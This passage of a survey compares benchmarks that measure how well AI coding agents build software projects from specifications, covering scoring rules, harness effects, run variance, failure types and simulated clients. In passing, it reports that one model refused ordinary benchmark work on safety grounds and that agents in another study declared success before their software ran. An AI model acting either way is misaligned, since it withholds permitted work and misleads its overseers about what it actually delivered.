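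The other 51 have no complete test result. In 28 of them the agent reached the two-hour limit, and in 19 it stopped without submitting. Three more ended because the model's reasoning reached its length limit, and in the last one something interrupted the hidden tests. All 51 score 0, the same as a project that failed one test, although nobody knows how well the unfinished code worked.

Models with the same score can fail in different ways. Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-6 Sol both solved six tasks in OpenCode. GPT-6 Sol submitted all 17 projects, and 11 of them had faults. Qwen3.8 Max submitted only six, all of which passed every test. It ran out of time on ten others and stopped without submitting the last. A user of GPT-6 Sol would need to look for faults in finished software, while a user of Qwen3.8 Max would more often have no finished software. Qwen3.8 Max's perfect record on its submissions is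 less impressive than it seems, because four of the six were tasks that at least 14 of the 18 pairs solved. It might have solved more with more time, but we can't tell from these results.

The same distinction matters for training. Yang and colleagues suggest using the tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. If the reward is the benchmark score, a model that missed one rule gets the same reward as one that did not submit, though the two need to learn different things.

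### Harness or chance

Four of the models ran in two harnesses each. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in Codex and 12 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. GPT-6 Sol solved 9 in Codex and 6 in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Anthropic's Claude Code but did better in OpenCode, with 14. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 10 in Claude Code and 9 in OpenCode.

A gap of three tasks is almost 18 percentage points on this benchmark, but it rests on very few disagreements. GPT-6 Astra's results with Codex and OpenCode differed on five tasks, and it passed four of those with Codex and one with OpenCode. If the harness made no difference, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen three times in eight. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, all three disagreements went the same way, which would happen by chance one time in four.

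Evaluators can separate the two explanations by running the same pair again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though nothing had changed between runs. Small differences early in a run led the agents to different solutions, even with the setting that should make a model's output repeatable.

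Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effects of rerunning a task and switching harnesses, using seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, depending on the run, and 38 in OpenCode, so the large gap between those harnesses on Zero2Repo did not appear on these tasks. Liu and Han calculate that even 45 tasks would reveal a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

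The four models on Zero2Repo had different outcomes in 14 of 68 comparisons (21%). That is more than the 13% Liu and Han found, but outcomes on Zero2Repo may also vary more between identical runs, because one failed test among hundreds is enough to fail a run.

Some harness effects are real. On a larger set of tasks, Liu and Han found that one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode. This is probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt a model to continue when its response is cut off at the length limit. Which harness gives the higher score can also depend on the kind of task. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9 points lower in Anthropic's own harness than in a neutral one on repository tasks, but 24 points higher on programming-contest problems.

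A few extra runs may not be enough to rank two pairs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) ran six pairs 52 times each on one machine-learning task. In comparisons using only three runs per pair, the weaker pair came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. That task has a continuous score, so the figures don't apply directly to Zero2Repo, but they make it hard to trust a ranking based on single runs.

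### Famous originals

Yang and colleagues deliberately took the first 11 tasks from well-known projects, which models have very likely seen in training. They replaced project names and other obvious clues, so Tomli became "Tomlparse". But the `precision-matters = 0.982492` example in the requirements document also appears in Tomli's public README. A model that recognises it may recall how the original library works, including details the specification leaves out.

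The original project can be part of the programming language. Python has included a version of Tomli, called *tomllib*, since version 3.11, and its documentation describes the same `parse_float` argument and the same ban on converters that return a dictionary or a list. An agent could import this module or compare its own results with it, but Zero2Repo's instructions forbid both. During validation, Yang and colleagues found one environment, which they don't name, where the programming tools contained the original project and could have given away the answers.

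Agents passed all the tests in 51% of their runs on the first 11 tasks and 31% of their runs on the later six. Memory of the famous projects may explain some of this gap, but so may programming language. Eight of the first 11 tasks are in Python, compared with only one of the later six, which also involves Node.js. The later tasks may also be harder. Seventeen tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

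Yang and colleagues plan to expand the benchmark to 30 to 50 tasks and repeat the runs. They left out Claude Fable 5.1 because it sometimes refused to continue on safety grounds while they were building the tasks.

### Is one failed test enough to fail a project?

A high average test pass rate can hide unfinished projects. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed 14 of the benchmark's 5,791 hidden tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code failed about 36. Their average pass rates were almost the same, at 99.8% and 99.5%, but GPT-6 Astra completed 15 projects and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 11, as the formula *pⁿ* would suggest. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports a similar gap for web applications, where the best models passed up to 98% of test plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of builds.

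A fault that causes few test failures can still do serious damage. The TOML task has 302 tests, and a library that converts every number to binary first might fail only a handful of them. It could pass around 99% of the tests, but every program that relied on it for exact prices would receive slightly wrong numbers without warning.

All-or-nothing scoring can also be too harsh. Mateega, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IDE-Bench*, describe a task on which three models passed 91.7% of the tests in all five of their attempts and scored 0 each time. They think the models implemented the main function correctly but missed details such as the output format. They recommend that a developer fix such code by hand rather than have the agent start again. Faulty tests probably didn't cause these failures, because two other models passed all the tests.

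That advice is harder to follow outside a benchmark. Someone who can see which test failed can quickly repair software that nearly passes, but a customer who receives the same software without the hidden tests doesn't know that it has a fault or where the fault is.

Over-strict tests are a more serious objection to the rule. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether the tests in SWE-bench-style benchmarks would reject some reasonable, correct solutions. The study flagged a task only when both models agreed that its tests were too strict. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro, and 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved.

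Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests on flagged Verified tasks and re-ran 2,186 failed solutions, of which 61% now passed. Some may have passed because the new tests were too weak, since 29% of failed solutions also passed when the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. The large difference between the two rates still suggests that over-strict tests had rejected many good solutions.

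Zero2Repo should have fewer tests that depend on names, file paths or exact messages missing from the specification, because its tests and interface contract were designed to match. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, found such tests in a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks whose specifications were release notes or language-model summaries. Almost no tasks had them in benchmarks whose developers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

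The results also give some direct evidence that the tests don't depend entirely on details an agent has no way to obtain. For 16 of the 17 tasks, at least one agent passed every test without seeing any of them, though memory of the original project might have supplied some of those details. No agent passed every test for the remaining task, the navigation filter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest, passing 316 of 320. If every strong model failed the same four tests, those tests would be worth checking, but Yang and colleagues haven't published which tests each submission failed.

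Without that detail, we also can't judge how serious the narrowest failure in the results is. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode passed 387 of 388 tests for a program that detects certain patterns in prose. Most people could still use the program if it misses one rare pattern, but few could if it crashes on a common type of file. For the library that signs messages, one failed test might mean that it accepts a forged signature, in which case nobody should use it. If the test is correct, a failure proves that the software breaks its specification, but whether the software is usable depends on which requirement it breaks and how often users need it.

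Scoring by feature would preserve more of this information. Zero2Repo's requirements documents contain 138 features in total, and evaluators could report how many work completely. *NL2Repo-Pro* (2026) organises its specifications by feature for 150 much larger libraries, on the grounds that a single verdict on the whole task doesn't show how much of the library works, and a test pass rate can overstate it.

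## Checking requirement by requirement what is missing or wrong (E2EDevBench)

E2EDevBench checks every requirement separately, while Zero2Repo gives each project a single score. Evaluators can therefore see which parts of a specification an agent skipped, half-built or got wrong. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three agent designs on E2EDevBench, then classifies 1,000 requirements that the agents did not meet.

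### From Python packages to requirements

The 50 projects come from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and each has more than five source files and a pytest suite. A language model removed trivial projects and those that depend on outside services or hard-to-install software. A script then built each remaining project and ran its tests. Zeng and colleagues drew ten projects at random from each quarter between early 2024 and early 2025. The average project has about 2,000 lines of code in 19 files, and 120 tests.

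A language model drafted each requirements document from the source code and the README, and people corrected the draft. The agent receives this document but no tests or code skeleton, so it can choose its own structure, and the original tests won't fit that structure.

### Adapting the tests to each project

After the agent finishes, a second agent, the migration agent, rewrites the original tests to fit the new code. Suppose a test of the original expense tracker calls `month_total(2026, 3)`, and the new tracker has a class `Ledger` with a method `total`. The migration agent changes the call and keeps the expected sum. Technical restrictions stop it from editing the project.

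A language model then receives the test results, the code and the requirements, and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts as implemented only if the model marks it as implemented every time.

Migration avoids the over-strict names that cause problems in other benchmarks, but if the migration agent connects a test to the wrong function, a correct project fails. The agent also produced only about 25 tests per project, while the average original suite had 120, so much of what the maintainers checked may have gone untested.

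Projects passed 93.1% of the tests written by the agents that built them, but only 59.7% of the migrated tests. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to hidden defects. Faulty migration could also explain part of it, and their figures don't separate the two causes.

To check the model's verdicts, three graduate students independently judged 546 requirements from ten finished projects. The model agreed with each student on 76% to 84% of them, nearly as often as the students agreed with one another (78% to 88%). But a student would have judged about one requirement in five differently, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Averages over 50 projects are more reliable, provided the errors don't all go in the same direction. They might, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the requirements, migrated the tests and judged the results, and it also powered half of the agents under test, so the builder and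 the judge could misread a requirement in the same way and the error would go unnoticed.

### One agent, two or three

All three designs use the same tools and have a limit of 200 steps per task. In the first, a single agent writes and tests the code. In the second, a developer agent writes all the code and hands it to a tester agent, which tests and repairs it. The third adds a designer agent that writes a plan for the developer. The table shows the average share of requirements that each design met.

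| Design | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Developer, then tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, developer, then tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

Zeng and colleagues think the single agent tested too early. It wrote its first test at about step 12, compared with step 28 for the pair, and they suggest that it then focused on small repairs and neglected the remaining requirements. But with the cheaper Flash model, the single agent did better than the pair, so the pair's advantage depends on the model. The three-agent design came last with both models. Zeng and colleagues suggest this was because the developer followed the designer's plan over the requirements, and so left out whatever the plan had omitted. They did not test either explanation experimentally.

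Results also varied between runs. In three runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the developer and tester met 796 requirements every time and another 526 in only one run. The agents probably relied little on memory of the original projects. Across all designs, they met 42% of the requirements in the projects from early 2025, which Zeng and colleagues treat as unseen, and 40% in the older ones.

### What the unmet requirements looked like

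The 1,000 unmet requirements come from the runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model classified them and people corrected the result.

| Kind of failure | Share | Example in the expense tracker |
|---|---:|---|
| Feature absent | 32.4% | There is no `export` command |
| Partly built | 18.1% | `list` ignores the end date |
| Built but wrong | 34.1% | `total` adds up March of every year |
| Broken by another part | 15.3% | `total` works, but `add` never saved the expenses |

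These shares come from the paper's own table. Its text gives 21.7% for partly built requirements, which would bring the total to 103.5%.

The partly built group consisted of empty placeholders (6.4%) and features that handled the main case but lacked some details (11.7%). The most common fault in the wrong implementations was incorrect core logic (17.7%), followed by a wrong class or function interface (10.4%) and wrongly formatted output (6.0%).

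Zeng and colleagues also traced each failure to the stage where it began. They assigned 55.8% to planning, where the agent overlooked the requirement (27.9%), misread or oversimplified it (22.2%), or chose an unsuitable architecture (5.6%). Another 38.6% arose while the agent was building, mostly because a feature relied on another that didn't work (21.0%) or because the agent handled only the usual case (12.5%). Technical problems that the agent couldn't solve accounted for only 3.2%.

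### Are most failures something other than coding errors?

Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly through omission and poor checking, and that the "vast majority" of failures are not coding errors. Their figures support this only if "coding error" is defined narrowly. Wrong code is the largest single category, slightly ahead of absent features. Absent and partly built requirements together make up 50.5% of failures. Failures passed on from other parts could count as omissions or coding errors, since the original fault may be a missing feature or a wrong one. Many programmers would also call a forgotten edge case a coding error, which would leave only absent features and empty placeholders as omissions, at 38.8%.

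The choice of sample may also favour the conclusion. The sample pools all three designs, and the one with a separate designer left the most requirements unmet. That design would supply about 42% of a random sample, and its failures are the ones Zeng and colleagues blame on bad plans.

The 5.7% of root causes attributed to poor checking understates the problem, because the classification gives each failure a single cause. An agent that checked each requirement before submitting would notice that `export` was missing, whatever had caused the omission. Better evidence of poor checking is that the agents' own tests had a 93.1% pass rate, although even the best design met little more than half of the requirements.

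The 3.2% figure supports a more modest claim, that agents seldom failed because the code was too hard for them to write.

### Requirements as browser scenarios

Shorter specifications produce a different mix of failures. *E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs 244 requirements for 46 small web applications, such as calculators and games, with 703 executable scenarios. Each scenario describes a starting state, a user action and an expected result in ordinary English, and a Python script carries it out in a browser. A requirement counts as met only if all its scenarios pass. The specification fixes identifiers for the buttons and fields as an interface contract.

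One requirement for a virtual piano is that clicking a key must play its sound and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The matching scenario has one step for the sound and two for the highlight. The script checks the highlight, but its code for the step "the system must play the sound" is just `pass`, a Python instruction that does nothing, so a silent piano would pass this scenario. A scenario for every requirement shows that someone intended to check each one, but an evaluator still has to read the scripts to learn what they check.

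GPT-Engineer running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with one model building the whole project, had the best result. It fully met 54% of the requirements and scored about 80% when partly met requirements earned partial credit. Many of the failures were therefore incomplete features, as in E2EDevBench.

MetaGPT, a multi-agent system from 2023, met at most 5.4% of the requirements with any model. In 44% of its failures, the code was inconsistent, with missing files or syntax errors, often because the programmer agent had ignored the architect's file structure. Another 25% of failures were missing requirements, and 31% were incomplete or inconsistent implementations. Liu and colleagues partly blame MetaGPT's product manager agent, which kept rewriting and shortening the requirements. The designer in E2EDevBench may have caused similar problems.

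The other systems omitted requirements much less often. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, experts found 166 failures across the five other set-ups, and only 4 of these were missing requirements. In 110 cases the feature mostly worked but had a minor error, such as an unhandled edge case. One likely reason for the few omissions is that E2EDev projects have about five requirements each, while the E2EDevBench projects that the students judged had about 55. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the cause.

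Two further studies found opposite kinds of failure, mostly missing code in one and incorrect code in the other. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent had to reproduce an old system's behaviour in a new one and failed on 100 of 331 instructions. In 94 cases something was missing, such as a validation rule or a database operation, and in only 6 was the implementation bad. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programs followed a precise specification, but many of them shared one mathematical mistake, which appeared across several agents and programming languages. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so the programs sometimes gave the wrong answer.

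### Projects that do not build, run or finish

E2EDevBench has no category for execution failures, and a check that only reads code can miss them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a project that doesn't compile or run can score more than 50 out of 100 on one measure of repository similarity.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded these failures separately in *ProjDevBench*. They gave agents 20 tasks, mostly in C++, from an automatic grading site for computer science students. Five tasks start from nothing, and the other 15 supply part of the code. The site compiles each submission, runs it within limits on time and memory, and returns a verdict. Each task allows between 2 and 18 submissions, and agents use the verdicts to improve their code.

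| Verdict | Submissions | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accepted | 484 | 27.4% |
| Wrong answer | 740 | 41.9% |
| Time limit exceeded | 246 | 13.9% |
| Runtime error | 124 | 7.0% |
| Compile error | 80 | 4.5% |
| Memory leak | 62 | 3.5% |
| Memory limit exceeded | 24 | 1.4% |
| Other | 8 | 0.5% |

The table counts submissions, so an agent that repeats an error five times adds five to the total. The table doesn't show how many finished projects had each error.

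Compile errors, the clearest execution failures, were fairly rare. Crashes and exceeded time limits were more common, at 20.9% together. Some of the slow programs gave correct answers. In a task that ranks programming teams, the agents' programs re-sorted the whole list after every change, though they only needed to move one team. Memory leaks, where a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, often came from errors that the agent hadn't planned for. In one task, 25 submissions leaked memory when they tried to convert invalid text into a number.

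A "wrong answer" verdict can mean that a feature is missing or that it is faulty. For a train-ticket system, every agent built user accounts and train searches but left out seat management. The grading site reports that omission the same way as an arithmetic error, so evaluators still need to compare the code with the requirements.

Agents also ignored stated constraints. A file-storage task limits memory to 6 MiB to make the program keep its data on disk. One agent's program kept the data in memory anyway and used 8.2 MiB.

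Running the program can't reveal every breach of this kind. For example, some tasks forbid certain standard libraries, but a program that uses one can still print all the right answers. Lu and colleagues therefore added a code review that uses scripts to search for forbidden items and a language model to judge subtler rules. The model agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 85.2% of yes-or-no questions about rule violations.

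Larger systems have more ways to fail before any test can run. *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark of business web services, lists causes including conflicting packages, wrong network ports, faulty database updates, and agents that declared success before the software was running.

### Linking each requirement to code and tests

Software engineers have long used requirement traceability to catch forgotten requirements. They keep a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. In the expense tracker, requirement 4 would link to a function in `report.py` and to the test that adds up March 2026. If requirement 5 links to no code, the `export` command is probably missing, and a reader can see this without running the program.

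AI-written code usually comes without such links, and recovering them later is difficult. According to *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), the standard test collections contain between 6,700 and 29,600 possible pairings of a requirement with a piece of code, and often only 1% to 5% of these are true links. Some requirements also depend on several files working together, so an evaluator who looks at one file at a time can miss the connection.

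In *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents create the links during development. A designer agent turns the requirements into diagrams, a developer writes the code and a tester runs it. A validator agent breaks the requirements into elements, such as a step or a condition that must hold beforehand. It asks a language model which part of the design covers each element, then parses the code to find where that part appears. If a link is missing, the validator reports it to the designer or the developer, for up to three rounds of repair.

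The tests used 125 descriptions of user tasks from a tourism system and an education system. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev had a success rate of 53.6% on the tourism tests, against 23.4% for ChatDev and 18.7% for MetaGPT. The three systems differ in many ways, so experiments that removed one agent at a time are better evidence of the links' effect. Using DeepSeek-V3.2, Chen and colleagues found that removing the validator cut the share of expected behaviours present in the code, as judged by a language model, from 54.8% to 39.9%. Removing the tester cut the success rate from 47.2% to 13.9%. The links helped agents notice missing behaviour, but running the code did far more to make it work.

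A language model wrote the evaluation tests from the task descriptions and the original code, and the team kept only tests that the original code, with its bugs, passed. TraceDev's record is also incomplete, because it links requirements to design and code but not to tests. Even complete links would not prove that the code is correct. The version of `total` that ignores the year has a requirement, a design and a function with the right name, so the validator would find nothing missing.

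Links can also help while an agent is writing code. *Repo0* (2026) describes a system that shows the agent the requirements related to each component. Without them, the test pass rate fell by 10 points on one of two repositories and stayed the same on the other. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which code must refer to a valid requirement to compile. This guarantees that a reference exists, though an agent could still attach it to the wrong code.

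### What has changed with stronger models

The agents in E2EDevBench ran on Gemini 2.5, and newer models leave out whole features less often, at least on small projects. Zero2Repo's requirements documents describe about eight features per task, so a submission missing one would fail roughly 12% of the tests if the tests were spread evenly across features. Most of the faulty submissions passed at least 90% of them, so they probably had every feature but got some detail wrong.

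A similar pattern appears when several agents build a system together. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), missing features accounted for 23.8% of failed checks, and incomplete logic or edge cases for 32.2%. Of the failed items, 86% earned partial credit. In one typical fault, deleting an account logged the user out but left their messages in place.

Newer models still miss requirements. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models carried out chains of change requests in existing repositories. About one failure in seven was a missed requirement, with the share ranging from 8% for GPT-6.1 to 21% for Claude Opus 4.8. Wrong logic made up 11% of all failures, and another 7% involved correct code that the agent had connected in the wrong place. These shares describe changes to existing software, so they aren't directly comparable with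 the E2EDevBench figures.

Large projects remain much harder. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) tested 13 models on building repositories from scratch. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score fell from 0.393 for projects with about 6 modules to 0.038 for those with about 119. The best model, GPT-5.6-terra, scored zero on 41% of all tasks. Five rounds of feedback from running the code raised that model's average score from 0.217 to 0.318.

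## Building from incomplete specifications (SWE-Clar and RepoCraft)

The agents in E2EDevBench often left out requirements that their specifications stated. Specifications can also be incomplete. Under requirement 3 of the expense tracker, `list` shows the expenses between a start date and an end date, but the requirement doesn't cover what should happen when there are none. One agent's tracker might print nothing and exit normally, while another's might print "No expenses found" and exit with an error code so that a script calling it can detect an empty period.

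Both programs meet requirement 3, but a test that expects a normal ending fails one of them, and a test that expects an error code fails the other. Either test therefore measures whether the agent guessed which behaviour the tester expected. Suppose a specification leaves ten such details open, and the agent must pass all ten tests to succeed. If it picks at random between two reasonable behaviours for each detail, then however well it programs, it will succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts.

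Benchmark developers can fill gaps in a specification when they find them, but people who commission software rarely write such complete specifications. SWE-Clar lets the agent ask for missing details. RepoCraft accepts many possible projects and adapts its tests to whatever the agent builds.

### A client who answers questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the original requests and the messages between clients and freelancers, inferring some from context. The benchmark has 512 requirements, about five per task. The agent receives an incomplete request and a starter project. Some starter projects already run, but none meets any of the requirements.

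The agent plays the freelancer and questions another model, which plays the client and has the complete requirements. The client must answer truthfully but not volunteer unrelated rules. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client must ask which part to discuss. A supervisor model checks each reply and returns it for revision if it is wrong, incomplete or reveals too much. The agent sees only approved replies. It can ask any number of questions, but it must finish asking before it writes any code.

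Two runs then start from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software and hidden acceptance tests check it. The implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes all of these tests. In the other run, the agent answers a question about each requirement, and a judge model compares its answers with reference answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incomplete one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The clarification score is the average of these points. The runs are separate because a question about empty results, for example, would alert the agent to a case it had overlooked.

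For every task, the tests accepted a reference implementation and an equivalent one, and rejected a version that broke one requirement. This is useful evidence that the tests aren't too strict, but weaker evidence that they catch faults, because only one requirement was broken in each task.

| Model | Implementation score | Requirements whose tests passed | Clarification score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
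| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 84.4% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 85.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 82.4% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks, the ranking at the top is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's completion rate runs from 58% to 76%. A model that meets 88.5% of requirements would complete about 54% of tasks with five requirements each if its failures were independent. GPT-6 Astra completed 67%, so its failures were somewhat concentrated in particular tasks.

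### How much the questions help

Li and colleagues also ran the two cheapest models without a client, and again with the complete requirements supplied at the start.

| Model and score | No client | Questions to the client | Complete requirements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, implementation | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, clarification | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, implementation | 5% | 39% | 71% |
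| GLM-5.3 Flash, clarification | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

Without a client, both models met more than a third of the requirements by studying the starter project and guessing, but they completed almost no tasks. They completed more than 70% of the tasks once they knew what the tests would check, so an evaluator who saw only the results without a client might badly underestimate how well the models can program.

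Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. It didn't close more partly because agents stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. An agent can't ask about a case, such as a period with no expenses, until it notices that the case could occur.

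Letting the agents ask questions while coding made the results worse. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused new answers with their earlier assumptions. The agents' clarification scores also fell, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Whether a right answer predicts right code

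Each requirement has its own question and its own tests, so a model's answers can be compared directly with its test results. When a model answered correctly, its code passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When it answered incorrectly, its code passed 34% to 68% of the time. A correct answer therefore suggests that the code is more likely to pass, though some of the link may arise because simple requirements are easier both to explain and to program.

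A wrong answer is a less reliable sign that the code will fail. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, answered 19 questions wrongly, but its code passed the tests for 13 of those requirements. Its code failed the tests for about 57 requirements in all, and the model had explained about 39 of these correctly. Most of its remaining failures therefore arose after it had understood the requirement, compared with only about a third of GLM-5.3's.

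In one task, a filter that matches nothing should return a valid empty list. GPT-5.6 Luna's answer didn't mention this case, so it earned half a point, but its code handled the case correctly. In another task, the same model correctly explained that malformed historical data should cause an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But its code first converted any input to a list, so an empty dictionary, which counts as malformed, became a valid empty list and raised no error.

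### What depends on the simulated client

The judge affects only the clarification score, but the client can affect both scores, because an agent that builds what a mistaken client asked for will fail a correct test.

The supervisor reviewed 4,418 replies and sent 561 back. About 300 of those drafts were wrong, and just under 60 were still wrong in their final form. Li and colleagues give no error rate for the other 3,857 replies, which the supervisor approved at once. GPT-5.6 Luna played client, supervisor and judge, so it may have missed its own misreadings in review. Li and colleagues say only that manual checks agreed with the judge's verdicts on a sample.

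GPT-6 Astra, which finished first, had another possible advantage because it had extracted the requirements and helped write the questions, tests and reference implementations. Two human reviewers cross-checked the tasks, but the study doesn't test whether a model does better on tasks it helped write.

Studies of simulated users on other kinds of task disagree about how much the choice of model matters. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching only the model that played the customer changed an agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) found little variation between simulators, and only 4 wrong replies among 312. Bias is harder to detect than wrong replies. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tried four sets of quality checks, and none detected a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback.

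A simulated client can also be accurate but unrealistically easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace simulated customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than the people and gave more information up front, which inflated the agents' success rates. SWE-Clar's client withholds information until the agent asks, but it has every requirement from the start and never changes them.

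In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how a client's behavior affects an agent's ability to clarify requirements. Their 341 tasks begin with a request of about 13 tokens for a game, a small app or a website, which the agent must turn into a full requirements document. When the simulated client was an expert, 45% of the agent's questions clarified at least one requirement. That fell to 18% with a vague client and 21% with one who kept changing the requirements. The documents were also less accurate with these two clients.

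GPT-5.6 Sol asked the least productive questions of the six models but wrote the most accurate requirements documents. It also wrote the best ones when it couldn't ask questions, so part of its lead probably comes from guessing well. Asking questions still improved the software. On the website tasks, it scored 0.27 when it built straight from the short request, 0.38 when it wrote a requirements document first, and 0.66 when it questioned the client before writing that document.

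Evaluators can limit the client's errors by giving it a script. *ClarEval* (2026) uses a lookup table as the client, so if the agent asks about the order of a list, the reply is "Sort it descending". *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the client to prepared records for 480 projects in 12 programming languages. A scripted client can't make up requirements, but it may fail to recognise a sensible question if the wording is unexpected. Agents in ICAE-Bench recovered only part of the performance they lost by starting without the full specification.

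### Accepting many possible projects

*RPG* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepoCraft, a benchmark in which the agent gets a short description of a well-known Python project and decides what to include. The six projects include scikit-learn for machine learning, pandas for data tables and Django for websites. The descriptions give the projects new names, such as MLKit-Py for scikit-learn.

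Functionality coverage is the share of the original's functional categories that appear in the agent's project. The 47 categories for scikit-learn, such as linear models and missing-value imputation, come from its documentation. A clustering algorithm places each of the agent's functions in the nearest category, or in an extra group if it fits none, and a language model corrects the result. One function is enough to cover a category, so a library with only ridge regression covers "linear models" as fully as one with ten such methods. For systems that produce a structured plan, the evaluators can take the list of functions from the plan, so coverage may include functions that don't work.

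Novelty is the share of functions that fit none of the original's categories. The examples include established forecasting methods, but also "interactive dashboards" and "NoSQL queries". The measure doesn't distinguish additions a user would welcome from those they would consider clutter, or check that the additions work.

To measure correctness, Luo and colleagues turned the original projects' tests into 1,052 tasks, each with a description of what the code should do. A language model searches the agent's project for a function that matches the description, then votes five times on whether it does. If the vote fails, the search starts again, up to three times in all. If the vote succeeds, the model rewrites the original test to fit the new function's name and arguments, and runs it. The voting rate is the share of tasks for which the vote finds a match, and the pass rate is the share for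 which the rewritten test passes.

This procedure introduces many errors. When the evaluators ran it on the original projects, which should pass their own tests, the pass rate was 81.0%. People who checked 200 tasks for one system found that the vote almost never rejected a correct match, but about 22% of the matches it accepted were wrong. In another check, 90 of 100 rewritten tests were correct.

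### The Repository Planning Graph and its successors

Luo and colleagues used RepoCraft to test their own system, ZeroRepo, which plans with a Repository Planning Graph instead of prose. The system selects features from a catalogue of 1.5 million software capabilities and groups them into modules. It then assigns them to folders, files and functions, and records how data passes between them. Finally, it writes each function after the ones it depends on, testing as it goes.

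| System (model) | Coverage | Novelty | Pass rate | Average lines of code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ZeroRepo (o3-mini) | 81.5% | 13.6% | 69.7% | 23,977 |
| ZeroRepo (Qwen3-Coder) | 75.1% | 9.2% | 57.3% | 36,941 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 54.2% | 6.7% | 33.9% | 10,587 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 42.0% | 0.6% | 14.5% | 1,485 |
| Codex CLI (o3 pro) | 28.4% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 612 |
| MetaGPT (o3-mini) | 16.6% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 225 |
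| Original projects | not scored | not scored | 81.0% | 97,820 |

These scores from 2025 are out of date, but they show how much the system around a model can matter. With o3-mini, MetaGPT had a pass rate of 4.5% and ZeroRepo had 69.7%. o3-mini also ran the evaluation, but ZeroRepo still led when people judged a sample of 100 tasks instead. Its pass rate was 62%, about 7 points lower than when o3-mini judged the same sample, and Claude Code's was 33%.

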